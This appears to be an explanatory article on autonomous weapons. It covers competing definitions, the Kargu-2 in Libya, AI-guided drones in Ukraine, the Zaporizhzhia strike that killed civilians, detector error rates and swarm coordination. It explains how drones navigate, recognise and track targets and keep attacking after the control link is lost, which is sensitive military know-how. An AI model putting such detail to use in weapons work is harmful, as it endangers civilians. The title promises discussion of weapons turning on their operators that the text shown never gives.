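# AI-directed drones and robots in war: how states use them against other populations, and how they could be turned on their operators

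## What autonomous weapons are and how states came to use them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Most armed drones now in use are not autonomous in this sense, because a person flies them or at least picks their targets. But armies have had weapons that can select and attack targets on their own for decades, and the war in Ukraine has given both sides strong reasons to hand more of the pilot's work to software. Governments and scholars still disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. This matters because a rule about autonomous weapons applies only to the weapons its definition covers.

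A person steers a remotely piloted weapon from a distance and gives the order to fire. The best-known example is the American Predator, whose crew watches a video feed, often from another continent, and launches the missile. An automated weapon responds in a fixed way to a fixed trigger, as a landmine does when someone steps on it. An autonomous weapon carries out a task in varying conditions, for instance by searching an area and choosing among the objects its sensors detect. Engineers have no agreed line between automated and autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, prefer a sliding scale, with simple mechanical devices at one end. They also caution against reading too much into the word "autonomy". Philosophers use it to mean free choice, while engineers mean only that a machine performs a task without someone directing it at that moment.

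### Degrees of human control

Military writers often sort weapons by a person's role in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and shooting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack; with a human on the loop, a person watches and can stop it; and with a human out of the loop, no person can intervene. Real weapons do not always fit these categories. *The Debate About Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Has Reached a Fever Pitch* (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, 2021) describes the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a flying bomb that circles an area until it finds or is given a target). Its crew usually programs a specific objective before launch, but the munition may then circle for hours, and nobody can know in advance exactly what it will hit or when.

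American officials sometimes wrongly describe their policy as requiring a human "in the loop". *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article by the news outlet NOTUS, quotes a Defense Department official as saying that under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive contains no such requirement. It calls for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it sets out how a weapon that attacks without a human authorizing the attack can be approved for development and use. Before the latest revision of the policy, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, had already pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop"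 never appeared in Pentagon policy.

### The steps of an attack

An attack consists of separate jobs, and software can take over one while people keep the rest. Someone or something must find a possible target, identify it, track it as it moves, decide to attack, strike, and assess the damage. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain and usually list its steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

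Finding a target can involve several automated tasks, with one program gathering sensor data, another analysing it, and a third flagging certain people or objects as hostile. A decision-support system does this work and recommends what to do, but soldiers make the decision and fire the weapon, which may have no autonomy. Software on a cheap camera drone can handle tracking by keeping the drone pointed at a vehicle that the pilot has marked on the screen. The Harpy automates every step from finding a target to striking it. Assessment comes last, and an army that believes it missed will probably strike again.

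Lundgren and Wood conclude from this that the loop labels leave out which steps the machine performs. They worry much less when a person identifies a target from their own knowledge of the situation and a machine then tracks it than when a machine finds the target and a person takes over the tracking. Both arrangements give one step to a human and one to a machine. They therefore prefer to speak of autonomous functions rather than autonomous vehicles.

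### Two definitions and four hard cases

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that meets this definition is still autonomous if a supervisor can stop it. The International Committee of the Red Cross gave its own account to UN talks in August 2021, in a statement that Rešlová reprints in the teaching case *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In this account, a person activates the weapon and something in the surroundings later triggers it by matching a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target. The user does not choose the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack.

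Neither definition mentions artificial intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says the American definition depends on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and hardly at all on how sophisticated the machine is.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous then depends largely on what "select" means. The researcher Heather Roff asked, in Future of Life Institute's *Problem Defining Autonomous Weapons*, whether it means anything different from "detect". The U.S. Department of Defense gives a partial answer through a second category, the semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. So if an operator sends out a munition to hit any tank of a given model, the weapon, not the operator, selects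 the target in the department's sense.

Lundgren and Wood treat the American and Red Cross definitions as two versions of one "standard view", and contrast it with a "demanding view" that requires something closer to understanding. Their clearest example of the demanding view is a 2017 British Ministry of Defence definition, since softened, that reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". In the same document, the ministry declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry chose such a demanding definition so that it could make that declaration.

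Applied to four kinds of weapon, the three texts give these results:

| Weapon | US Defense Department | Red Cross | Britain, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Fits the definition, but outside the directive | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Ship's automatic defence gun | Autonomous, with a supervisor | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | Depends on how the operator uses it | Autonomous in its usual use | Not autonomous |
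| FPV drone with terminal guidance | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |

A mine attacks whoever steps on it, with no operator nearby. Its target profile is anything heavy enough to set it off. Lundgren and Wood accept that the standard view counts mines as autonomous weapons. The Pentagon avoids this consequence by exempting mines from its directive, which limits the policy's scope but doesn't change the definition.

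Many warships carry a radar-directed gun that can fire on incoming missiles without waiting for an order, because the crew may have only seconds to respond. A sailor can switch it off. The U.S. Department of Defense classes such a gun as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. It exempts these systems from the special senior review required for other autonomous weapons, provided that they defend a crewed ship or base and target objects rather than people. The Red Cross's 2021 proposal could also allow such a gun. It called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and for limits on the rest. The Red Cross noted that existing autonomous weapons mostly attack military objects for short periods, away from civilians and under close supervision.

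The American and Red Cross texts may classify the radar hunter differently, depending on how it is used. If the operator sends it to circle until any radar of a certain type switches on, both texts make it autonomous. The second case is an operator who has located one radar battery and launches the munition where no other radar is likely to transmit. The Pentagon would class this as semi-autonomous, a category that includes homing munitions that lock on after launch, so long as the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will meet only the chosen target. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical* likewise interprets the policy to mean that a loitering munition waiting to strike a target designated by a person is not autonomous. But the munition's mechanism is the same in both cases, and the Red Cross bases its definition on that mechanism,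 in which a signal that fits a profile triggers the attack at a moment the user did not pick. On that wording the second case might still count as autonomous, although the user did choose the target, and the Red Cross statement does not settle the question.

An FPV (first-person view) drone is a small, cheap drone whose pilot sees through its camera. Terminal guidance is software that steers the drone through the last part of its flight, so it can still hit the target if the radio link breaks. The Pentagon explicitly classes this function as semi-autonomous, provided that an operator selected the target. The drone also falls outside the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon, because the pilot chose the particular vehicle to attack. A software update that let the same drone choose a vehicle itself would make it autonomous under both definitions, without changing how it looks.

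Lundgren and Wood are dissatisfied with both views. Read literally, the standard view covers combat dogs and a propaganda chatbot that picks its own audience. Their main objection to the demanding view is to a 2022 definition by the scholars Taddeo and Blanchard, which requires an artificial agent that can change its own internal states. They argue that a weapon that rewrote its own rules in the field could not pass the legal tests for new weapons, so accepting the definition would settle the debate against such weapons before it started. Their objection is only partly fair, because in the passage they quote, the weapon "may also" be able to change its rules but doesn't have to be.

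Their solution is a minimal definition, close to the American one, to which users add the details their purpose requires, such as which functions are autonomous and to what level, whether the weapon targets people or objects, and whether it works in a swarm. The four cases above give this some support, because "autonomous" covers both a landmine and a ship's gun, and the added details distinguish them.

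Official definitions are changing. The UN expert group's 2026 wording largely follows the Pentagon's but covers only weapons that can engage a target in a way that causes loss of life. Lundgren and Wood find even this too loose, since debris from a destroyed missile can kill people on the ground. A US presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* urged the Pentagon to use the update to extend the definition to software that selects targets and directs drones, arguing that the choice of what to attack is shifting to such software. Lundgren and Wood, writing in November, still treated the 2023 text as the American definition.

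### From the Predator and the Harpy to Libya

Remote control and autonomy developed side by side. The United States flew the Predator over the Balkans in the 1990s as a reconnaissance aircraft and began firing missiles from it in 2001, which increased the distance between the attacker and the attack. In a 2013 report, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote that drones let those who control lethal force sit "behind computers in faraway places". He warned in the same report, which Rešlová excerpts, that autonomous robots would also distance people from the decision to kill.

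Israel had a weapon that worked without a pilot before anyone had armed a Predator. Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. James Vincent of The Verge compares it to a cross between a missile and a fixed-wing drone. A crew fires it from the ground into a target area, where it scans for radar emissions and dives onto any source it detects. Troops often turn their radars off because the emissions give them away, but they have to turn them back on to see aircraft, and the Harpy can circle while it waits. Vincent says it can fly for up to nine hours, while the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts gives a figure of two and a half. The manufacturer markets the Harpy as an autonomous weapon. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn remarked to Vincent that a child walking down the street does not carry a powerful radar, so the Harpy is unlikely to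 mistake a civilian for a target.

The Kargu-2, a small attack quadcopter from the Turkish company STM, has no such built-in limit. KPBS (2021) reported that it can operate both manually and autonomously. In *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (Lieber Institute at West Point, 2021), the international lawyer Hitoshi Nasu described it as a weapon for use against people, with software that classifies what the camera sees. STM's publicity lists both people and vehicles as targets.

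In late March 2020, Libya's UN-backed government, with Turkish support, began an offensive out of Tripoli and drove back the troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. A year later, in paragraphs that Rešlová quotes, a UN panel of experts wrote that convoys and retreating soldiers were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and by other loitering munitions. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

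Several publications took this to mean that robots might have hunted down people on their own for the first time. The panel did not establish that. Because it wrote "or", it is unclear which weapon carried out which attack. A drone that can attack without a radio link may still have attacked with one, and the phrase "remotely engaged" fits poorly with the idea that nobody was at the controls. As Lieber Institute also noted, the panel did not state for certain that an unsupervised weapon killed anyone. Vincent connected a later phrase about "significant casualties" with Haftar's troops, but in the quoted paragraph it directly follows a mention of their Pantsir air-defence systems and seems to refer to those. Government forces also used rockets and howitzers in the same offensive, making it even harder to attribute any death to a particular drone.

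Specialists who read the report drew different conclusions. Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the attacks used machine-learning software. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, said only that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously. STM denied that the drone had this capability, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, but this is hard to reconcile with the company's publicity. Witnesses could not have determined whether the drone was operating autonomously, because a Kargu-2 looks the same either way. Nasu considered the search for a first victim a distraction, and asked instead whether such a drone could recognise a soldier who was wounded or trying to surrender.

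### The change of scale in Ukraine

After Libya, the main change was in scale. Three countries had armed drones in 2010 and more than 40 had them by 2024, according to *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army's research centre, which draws on 38 interviews. In 2022 seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year. By 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year. Ukrainian forces used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025.

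Molloy attributes to small drones roughly 80 per cent of battlefield casualties and 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. These wartime figures deserve some caution, particularly because the soldiers interviewed come from one side. CSIS, using a different measure, says drones account for about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides.

Drones can be used on this scale without being autonomous. CSIS estimates that one FPV strike takes three to six people, including a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who approves the attack. Most of these drones also depend on a continuous radio link, and crash or drift off course without it. Both armies therefore have reason to automate, so that strikes need fewer people and drones keep working when jamming drowns the control signal in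 noise.

It is less clear how far states have taken autonomy than how many drones they produce. Ukraine tested unsupervised drones in 2024, and CSIS describes automatic target recognition and navigation aids as routine there by mid-2026. CSIS also states that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, but a few pages later it says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. It had earlier described a Russian drone, the V2U, as fully autonomous. These statements are consistent only if "fully autonomous" covers less than the whole chain from search to strike.

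## How a drone finds and strikes a target without its pilot

An FPV drone normally needs its pilot until it explodes. The pilot finds the way, recognises the target, keeps it in view and steers into it, all through a radio link that an enemy can jam. Engineers have written software for each of these jobs, and a drone can carry it for one or all of them. On most AI-guided drones in Ukraine, a person still picks the target and the software only finishes the attack. Both Russia and Ukraine have also tested drones whose software picks the target, and Ukrainian investigators blame one of the Russian drones for the deaths of three civilians in July 2026.

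### Why jamming made autonomy worth buying

Terminal guidance now lets Ukrainian drones hit their targets even when jamming has cut off the pilot. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months from late 2024, left "a bit disillusioned" and described standard FPV drones as highly susceptible to jamming. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, uses his experience to show how much changed in the months after he left.

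The pilot's link to the drone tends to fail near the end of the flight, when the drone is low, far away and close to the jammers that protect the target. Losing control in those last few seconds can waste the drone and nearly all the crew's work. An army can avoid this by connecting drone and pilot with a fibre-optic cable, and both sides do so. But the cable is heavy, and CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* notes that it reduces how much explosive a drone can carry and how long it can fly, while simple guidance software does neither.

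The software also has to be cheap. If it doubles the share of drones that hit, it saves money as long as it costs less than a second drone, even without counting the crew's time. Russia's Molniya, a foam-and-plywood aircraft that began as a garage project, cost about $300 in its first version, and every model now in mass production has basic AI functions. CSIS cites about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with about 400 of the Lancet, a more refined Russian loitering munition that costs around $50,000.

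Besides countering jamming, autonomy can help protect drone crews. Russia's Rubicon unit hunts Ukrainian drone pilots, and a drone that needs no constant link lets its crew stay farther from the front. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which draws on more than a dozen interviews from the spring of 2026, quotes a developer with Ukraine's National Guard, call sign Walrus, as saying that one operator could also control strikes on several targets at once.

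### Finding the way

Suppose a crew launches a small winged drone at a supply road 40 kilometres away, and jamming has made satellite navigation useless along the route. The drone's motion sensors can estimate how far and in which direction it has flown, but small errors add up, so the estimate may be badly wrong after a long flight.

Terrain matching corrects this drift. Before launch, the crew loads pictures of the ground along the route onto the drone. In flight, a camera photographs the ground, and a program searches the stored pictures for the same pattern of roads, field edges and buildings. A match shows where the drone is, and the autopilot steers it back on course. The program repeats this throughout the flight, so the motion sensors' errors have little time to grow. Russia's V2U drone also uses a laser altimeter, which measures its height above the ground and helps it stay low.

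Matching works badly where the ground has few features or has changed since someone took the pictures. Snow can hide field edges, and a lake has almost nothing to match. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes drones for Ukraine that navigate this way, told Euromaidan Press that the neural network doing the matching was impressive but only "one piece of 35 other things that need to work well".

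### Recognising a target

Terrain matching can bring the drone to the supply road, but it cannot distinguish a military truck from a bus. For that the drone uses a detector, usually a neural network, which is a program that learns its rules from examples. Developers give it thousands of pictures in which people have drawn boxes around objects and labelled them, then adjust the network until its boxes and labels mostly match the human ones. In flight, the network processes each camera frame and returns a list of boxes, each with a label, such as "truck", and a confidence score.

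Someone has to decide in advance how high a score must be before the drone acts on it. A lower threshold makes the detector miss fewer trucks, such as those parked under trees, but also flag more tractors by mistake. Better training can reduce both kinds of error, but with any given detector the developer has to accept more of one to get fewer of the other.

A confidence score is also different from the chance that the label is right. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, showed Euromaidan Press a model that marked Russian vehicles with confidence scores, which reached 90 per cent for some of the nearer ones. The model generates these scores itself, so to find out how often it is right, developers have to check its labels against the correct ones, using pictures that it did not train on and that resemble conditions at the front. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems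 Forces told the same outlet that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot, although developers had trained the software on plenty of footage of Russian tanks.

Distance causes some of these misses, because detection becomes much less reliable when the target covers only a few pixels. A drone therefore needs a good camera as well as good software, and thermal cameras are expensive. A larger network might recognise more, but it needs a more powerful computer, which adds weight and drains the battery. Developers have to limit the quality of the camera and computer they fit to a drone that will fly only once.

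Once the software has marked a truck in the camera image, it must calculate the truck's position on the ground for the autopilot. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes how the company's software, which was tested in Sweden, does this. The program stores the usual dimensions of each type of vehicle and works out the distance from how large the vehicle appears. It then combines this distance with the drone's position and the camera's direction to locate the vehicle. In field tests, a single frame gave an error of between 0.5 and 5 per cent, and averaging over many frames brought the estimate to within one or two metres of the true position. Because the method relies on the type of vehicle, misidentifying the vehicle would also tend to produce a wrong location.

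If the camera picks up several vehicles, Scaleout's program scores each one by criteria that people set for the mission and passes the highest-scoring one to the steering software. If a vehicle with a higher score appears later, the drone can switch to it. People decide which kinds of vehicle matter most, but the weapon is autonomous because its software selects the particular vehicle to attack from those the camera records.

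### Following the target to impact

The detector treats each frame as a new picture. Tracking software links the frames by identifying the truck in one as the same truck in the next. It predicts where the truck will appear next and looks there first. This keeps the drone from switching to a similar truck nearby and lets it keep tracking when the detector momentarily finds nothing.

Delay is a problem at this stage. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 60 centimetres in 30 milliseconds, the longest delay Scaleout can accept between a picture and the result. If the truck disappears behind a barn, the company's program stores its last known position, flies the drone towards it and keeps searching. Another truck of the same type could then become the target without anyone noticing.

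Many cheaper drones have no detector of this kind. The pilot of a Molniya locks on to a target on the screen, and the software then follows a moving patch that stands out from its background. According to CSIS, the software does not classify what it is following. It will therefore follow a bus as readily as a tank if the pilot marks one. Terminal guidance works in much the same way with either kind of tracker. The software measures how far the target is from where it should be in the picture and corrects the drone's course many times a second until the drone hits.

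The Lancet seems to fall between the two. A Lancet operator said in an interview that he can switch on a feature called "Ira" for the final approach, and that it "takes over and does the job". CSIS traced the name to IRRA, software that the drone's maker, ZALA Aero, sells for civilian work such as inspecting energy infrastructure, and inferred that Ira is the same software. Outsiders have trouble telling when such a feature is on. ZALA has credited Lancets with attacks on fast Ukrainian sea drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one strike thought the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

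### When the link drops

The effect of a lost link depends on how far the attack has gone and how the drone's makers designed it. If the pilot has not yet chosen a target, terminal guidance has nothing to follow, and an ordinary FPV drone is probably lost. A Molniya drone continues the attack if its pilot has already locked on.

From that moment, jamming the control signal no longer protects the people under attack, and no one can call the drone back. The attack goes ahead even if a child runs up to the truck or the soldiers beside it raise their hands. This last part of the flight may take only seconds on a short FPV approach, but the longer the drone flies after the lock, the more the scene can change from what the pilot saw when approving the target.

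The Danish company Nordic Wing, which is selling its Raptor strike drones to Sweden, has a person confirm the target before terminal guidance begins. Nordic Defence Sector's *A dream come true* reports that a Raptor destroys itself in the air if it cannot find its target, runs low on power, suffers a critical failure or loses its radio link for a prolonged period. This protects bystanders, but it also lets an enemy destroy the drone by jamming its radio link for long enough.

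The Russian V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried modems for mobile networks; those from October and November had no modem or other external link. Without a link, the drone has no control signal for an enemy to jam, but its operators cannot stop it after launch.

### What is in use in late 2026

AI-guided drones are now used on a large scale in the war in Ukraine, although in 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, still judged that neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian army was using them that way. According to Axe, short-range FPV quadcopters were the first to get AI targeting in large numbers, starting in 2025. Winged "middle-strike" drones followed in 2026, and since the spring they have been attacking Russian supply convoys up to about 240 kilometres from the front. Ukraine makes tens of thousands of these drones a year, and Axe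 thinks they could be decisive.

Axe's claim that AI guidance has "largely solved" the jamming problem applies to the final approach, after a pilot has picked the target. The officer whose software kept missing targets was describing the search for a target, which is much harder. That difference helps explain why guidance for the final approach reached mass production first.

LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) cites soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade on the Bumblebee, a drone from former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. Its software can recognise a target from a stored database, lock on and guide the drone to impact, and the drone can work with or without a pilot.

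Russia fits basic terminal guidance as standard on its Molniya drones. It also has AI guidance on Geran drones, which are long-range attack drones it developed from Iran's Shahed. Geran drones originally flew to coordinates that the crew entered before launch.

People who follow the war closely disagree about whether either side has reached full autonomy. Most of those who spoke to Euromaidan Press in the spring said nobody had a reliable weapon that navigates, searches, selects and strikes by itself. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War said automatic decision-making was still missing. Walrus said both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. CSIS classes the V2U as fully autonomous. The disagreement is partly about whether a weapon has to work reliably and in large numbers before it counts. Several attacks suggest that fully autonomous weapons exist,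 at least as experiments.

### Attacks in which software picked the target

The earliest such attack in Ukraine for which there is a detailed account took place in mid-2024 and was first reported by New Scientist in June 2026. A Ukrainian team sent ten quadcopters 3 to 5 kilometres towards Russian positions around Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. In what the team called "Terminator mode", the drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked without anyone approving the choice. They sent back no video, so the claim that they killed Russian soldiers rests on a later inspection of the area.

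*Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) attributes the claim to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. Kyiv officially requires human involvement in such attacks and has not confirmed the claim. The journal distinguishes the test from the many attacks in which a drone flies without a live link but a person has usually chosen the target first. In the test, before the software had found anything, the team gave it authority to choose the target.

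The account is more specific than the UN panel's paragraph on the Kargu-2 in Libya because it gives a place, a number of drones and a named person who vouches for it. But that person develops drones and has a reason to advertise them. An inspection can reveal bodies and drone fragments, but not what the software detected, how often it flagged the wrong thing, or whether another weapon killed some of the dead on a heavily contested part of the front. The attack probably took place, and the deaths are plausible, but the test provides almost no evidence about accuracy.

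The physical evidence that the V2U can attack without a pilot became stronger over time. CSIS reports that in May 2025, seven V2Us detected a concentration of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route and attacked. It treats this as a decision by the drones' software. But V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have been involved. It is much harder to argue that an operator was involved with the later drones without modems.

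The best-documented case is the attack on Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, on July 6, 2026. A small Russian drone flying towards a petrol station crashed into a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Ukrainian investigators concluded from the wreckage of this drone and others that Russian operators had programmed it to fly to that station and that, once it was close, its software was to pick the exact object to hit, most likely a propane tank (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*).

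The investigators thought so partly because the drones had cameras but no antennas through which an operator could have steered them. The drones carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, and the one in the July 6 drone was not encrypted. Ukrainian specialists could therefore see the terrain images that kept the drone on course, and code that showed which kinds of object its developers had trained it to attack. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, adds that the drone was flying in a group of about six and that none of them was transmitting. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The analysis of the code comes only from Ukrainian officials and experts, but the missing antennas and the computers fit it well.

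Kramer quotes Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, who said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. CSIS had already written about civilian casualties from the V2U, but casualties can include the wounded, so both statements could be true.

People chose the petrol station, so calling the drone "guided entirely by AI" somewhat overstates the software's role. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the drone as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". It is autonomous under the Red Cross definition, because a match with a target profile determined exactly what it would attack. Whether it is autonomous under the Pentagon's text is less clear, because the tanks at one named station are arguably a "specific target group" that an operator had selected. The three people died because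 the drone hit a wall before it reached the tanks. Its operators had given it a civilian target, and a more accurate detector would not have changed that choice.

Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says Ukraine is testing its own in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those attacks.

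A Swedish trial in January 2026 shows the same technology under closer control. It took place in Karlskoga, at a demonstration the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors held for about 20 start-ups and technology companies. A small drone running Scaleout's software flew over a snow-covered test range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest and dropped an explosive on it. The strike received wider attention only in September, when the technology site TechRadar published *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026).

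The drone relied on a map that people had drawn, as Amir's headline notes. People also defined the mission, set the limits and started the system. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Amir's article, says that the drone stayed connected and a pilot stood by throughout, but never had to step in. The drone therefore had a human on the loop, whereas nobody could have stopped the ten Ukrainian quadcopters once they had cut their link.

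Accounts of the trial differ in some details. Scaleout's article opens with a drone that has no network connection, but InternetUA reports that there was one, so the article is probably describing the software's ability to work without it. The article also names the aircraft as the Airolit S1 and lists launcher, command and radar vehicles as the target types. InternetUA names BAE's ALMA drone, as does the company's own *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, so the article may cover more than one flight. The software worked at minus 18 degrees, in fog and against snow, which is a serious test of a camera-based system. But the test range had only a few military vehicles and no traffic, which made it easy to avoid hitting the wrong target.

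### How often a flag is wrong

A detector that performs well on a test range can be wrong about most of the objects it flags in a town, even if its error rates stay the same. A hypothetical detector catches 95 per cent of lawful targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else. It examines 1,000 objects each time, and only the number of lawful targets among them changes.

| Among 1,000 objects | 50 lawful targets | 5 lawful targets | No lawful targets |
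|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags (95% of lawful targets) | 47.5 | 4.75 | 0 |
| Wrong flags (2% of everything else) | 19 | 19.9 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are right | 71% | 19% | 0% |

The number of wrong flags stays at about 20 in all three cases, because almost everything in view is something other than a target, but the number of correct flags falls with the number of targets. About 70% of flags are right when there are 50 targets, and only about 20% when there are five. If the soldiers have left, all of the flags mark things the drone must not attack.

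The first column might describe a stretch of the front that civilians have fled, and the second a town with a few military vehicles among the cars, vans and tractors. In a larger town, with the same five targets among 10,000 objects, the detector would produce about 200 wrong flags, and only about 2 per cent of all its flags would be right. If an army tested the detector at the front and then used it in the town, the share of correct flags it had measured would no longer apply.

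Improving the detector enough to make up for this is difficult. For its flags to be right as often with five targets in 1,000 objects as with 50, it would have to cut the share of non-targets it wrongly flags from 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. For 95 per cent of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one non-target in 4,000. Developers can raise the confidence threshold, but the drone then misses more real targets. Examining the same object in many frames helps with blur and bad angles, but much less with a tractor that resembles a military vehicle in every frame. Enemies can also deploy decoys that look like targets.

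The example is simpler than a real attack. A drone with one warhead attacks one object, and it should do better than these averages if its software picks the flagged object with the highest score. But appearance alone doesn't determine whether a target is lawful, since a wounded or surrendering soldier may look much like any other. The radar-hunting Harpy mostly avoids lookalikes, but a camera-based drone has to distinguish its targets from everything else on the street.

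Some experts argue that AI makes weapons safer, and even that the law should one day require it, because an artillery shell cannot examine what it is about to hit. The example supports them when the software checks a choice that a person has already made. Suppose that nine in ten of the targets a pilot picks are lawful, and that the drone attacks only if the same detector agrees. If the pilot and the detector make mistakes independently, more than 99 per cent of the attacks will be against lawful targets. In practice the figure would be lower, because the detector may well misidentify the same vehicles as the pilot. But a detector that checks one chosen object has only one chance to raise a false alarm, rather than the thousands it would have if it searched a town.

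A person could also check the software's flags. In the second column of the table, this would mean looking at about 25 pictures to find about five real targets. That is manageable, but only if the drone still has a link to send the pictures. The V2U without a modem and the ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar could not have sent them, so in those attacks any wrong flag that the software acted on would have become a strike.

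## How groups of drones divide the work among themselves

A swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and divide tasks without a separate pilot for each drone. Most of the mass attacks that newspapers call swarms do not fit this description, because each drone follows a route that people planned before launch. Ukraine has used small swarms in combat since 2024, usually of three to ten drones. China, the United States and Russia have shown or tested parts of this technology, but there is much less evidence that they have used it in combat.

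### A salvo and a swarm

Swarms and salvos differ in what happens after defenders shoot a drone down. In a swarm, the remaining drones register the loss and one of them takes over the task. In a salvo, the lost drone's target survives unless someone sends another drone. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an article from a Ukrainian military news site, makes a similar distinction. It calls a hundred drones on programmed routes a large salvo and reserves "swarm" for groups that share information and redistribute targets after losses.

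By this test, Russia's raids with Geran drones are salvos. Russia launches hundreds at a time, mixes in Gerbera decoys and varies the routes and heights, so that the defenders have too many aircraft to track and waste interceptors on some that carry no warhead. According to Militarnyi, there is no known public evidence that the drones reassign targets in flight. Some decoys may relay radio messages, which a swarm would need, but relaying alone does not divide the work.

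People can also do all the coordinating in advance. On June 1, 2025, after 18 months of preparation, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases in Operation Spiderweb with 117 FPV drones it had smuggled deep into Russia. The drones did not work as a swarm. In December 2024, dozens of ground robots and FPV drones attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, without any infantry. They did not work as a swarm either, and people steered them remotely, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

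### Who assigns the tasks

Under central control, one computer collects reports from all the drones and uses them to assign each drone its task. A commander can stop the attack from one place. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes something close to this for cargo flights. An operator marks an area on a map, the system calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding, and the operator flies each drone by hand only in the last minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry calls the drones "invulnerable" to electronic warfare because they fly without GPS, but it also credits secure communications, and the operator needs a link to each drone to fly it by hand.

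A centrally controlled drone that loses contact can finish its last task but cannot get a new one, and the central station cannot detect whether the drone is still flying. If the station fails, none of the drones can get new tasks.

Engineers can instead make one drone the leader. It keeps the link to the operator and passes routes and orders to the others, which can be cheaper and need only enough radio range to reach the leader. The group loses only one drone if a follower drops out of contact, but if the leader does, the whole group is without orders until another drone takes its place. If jamming cuts the leader off from only half the group, that half may appoint a second leader while the first is still giving orders.

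In a fully distributed swarm, each drone keeps its own list of which drone is doing which task and updates it from its neighbours' messages, so losing any one drone does not stop the group. But if jamming splits ten drones into two groups of five, the software in each group may treat the missing five as destroyed and reassign their tasks, so that both groups attack the same targets. A distributed swarm is also harder to stop, because the order has to reach every drone.

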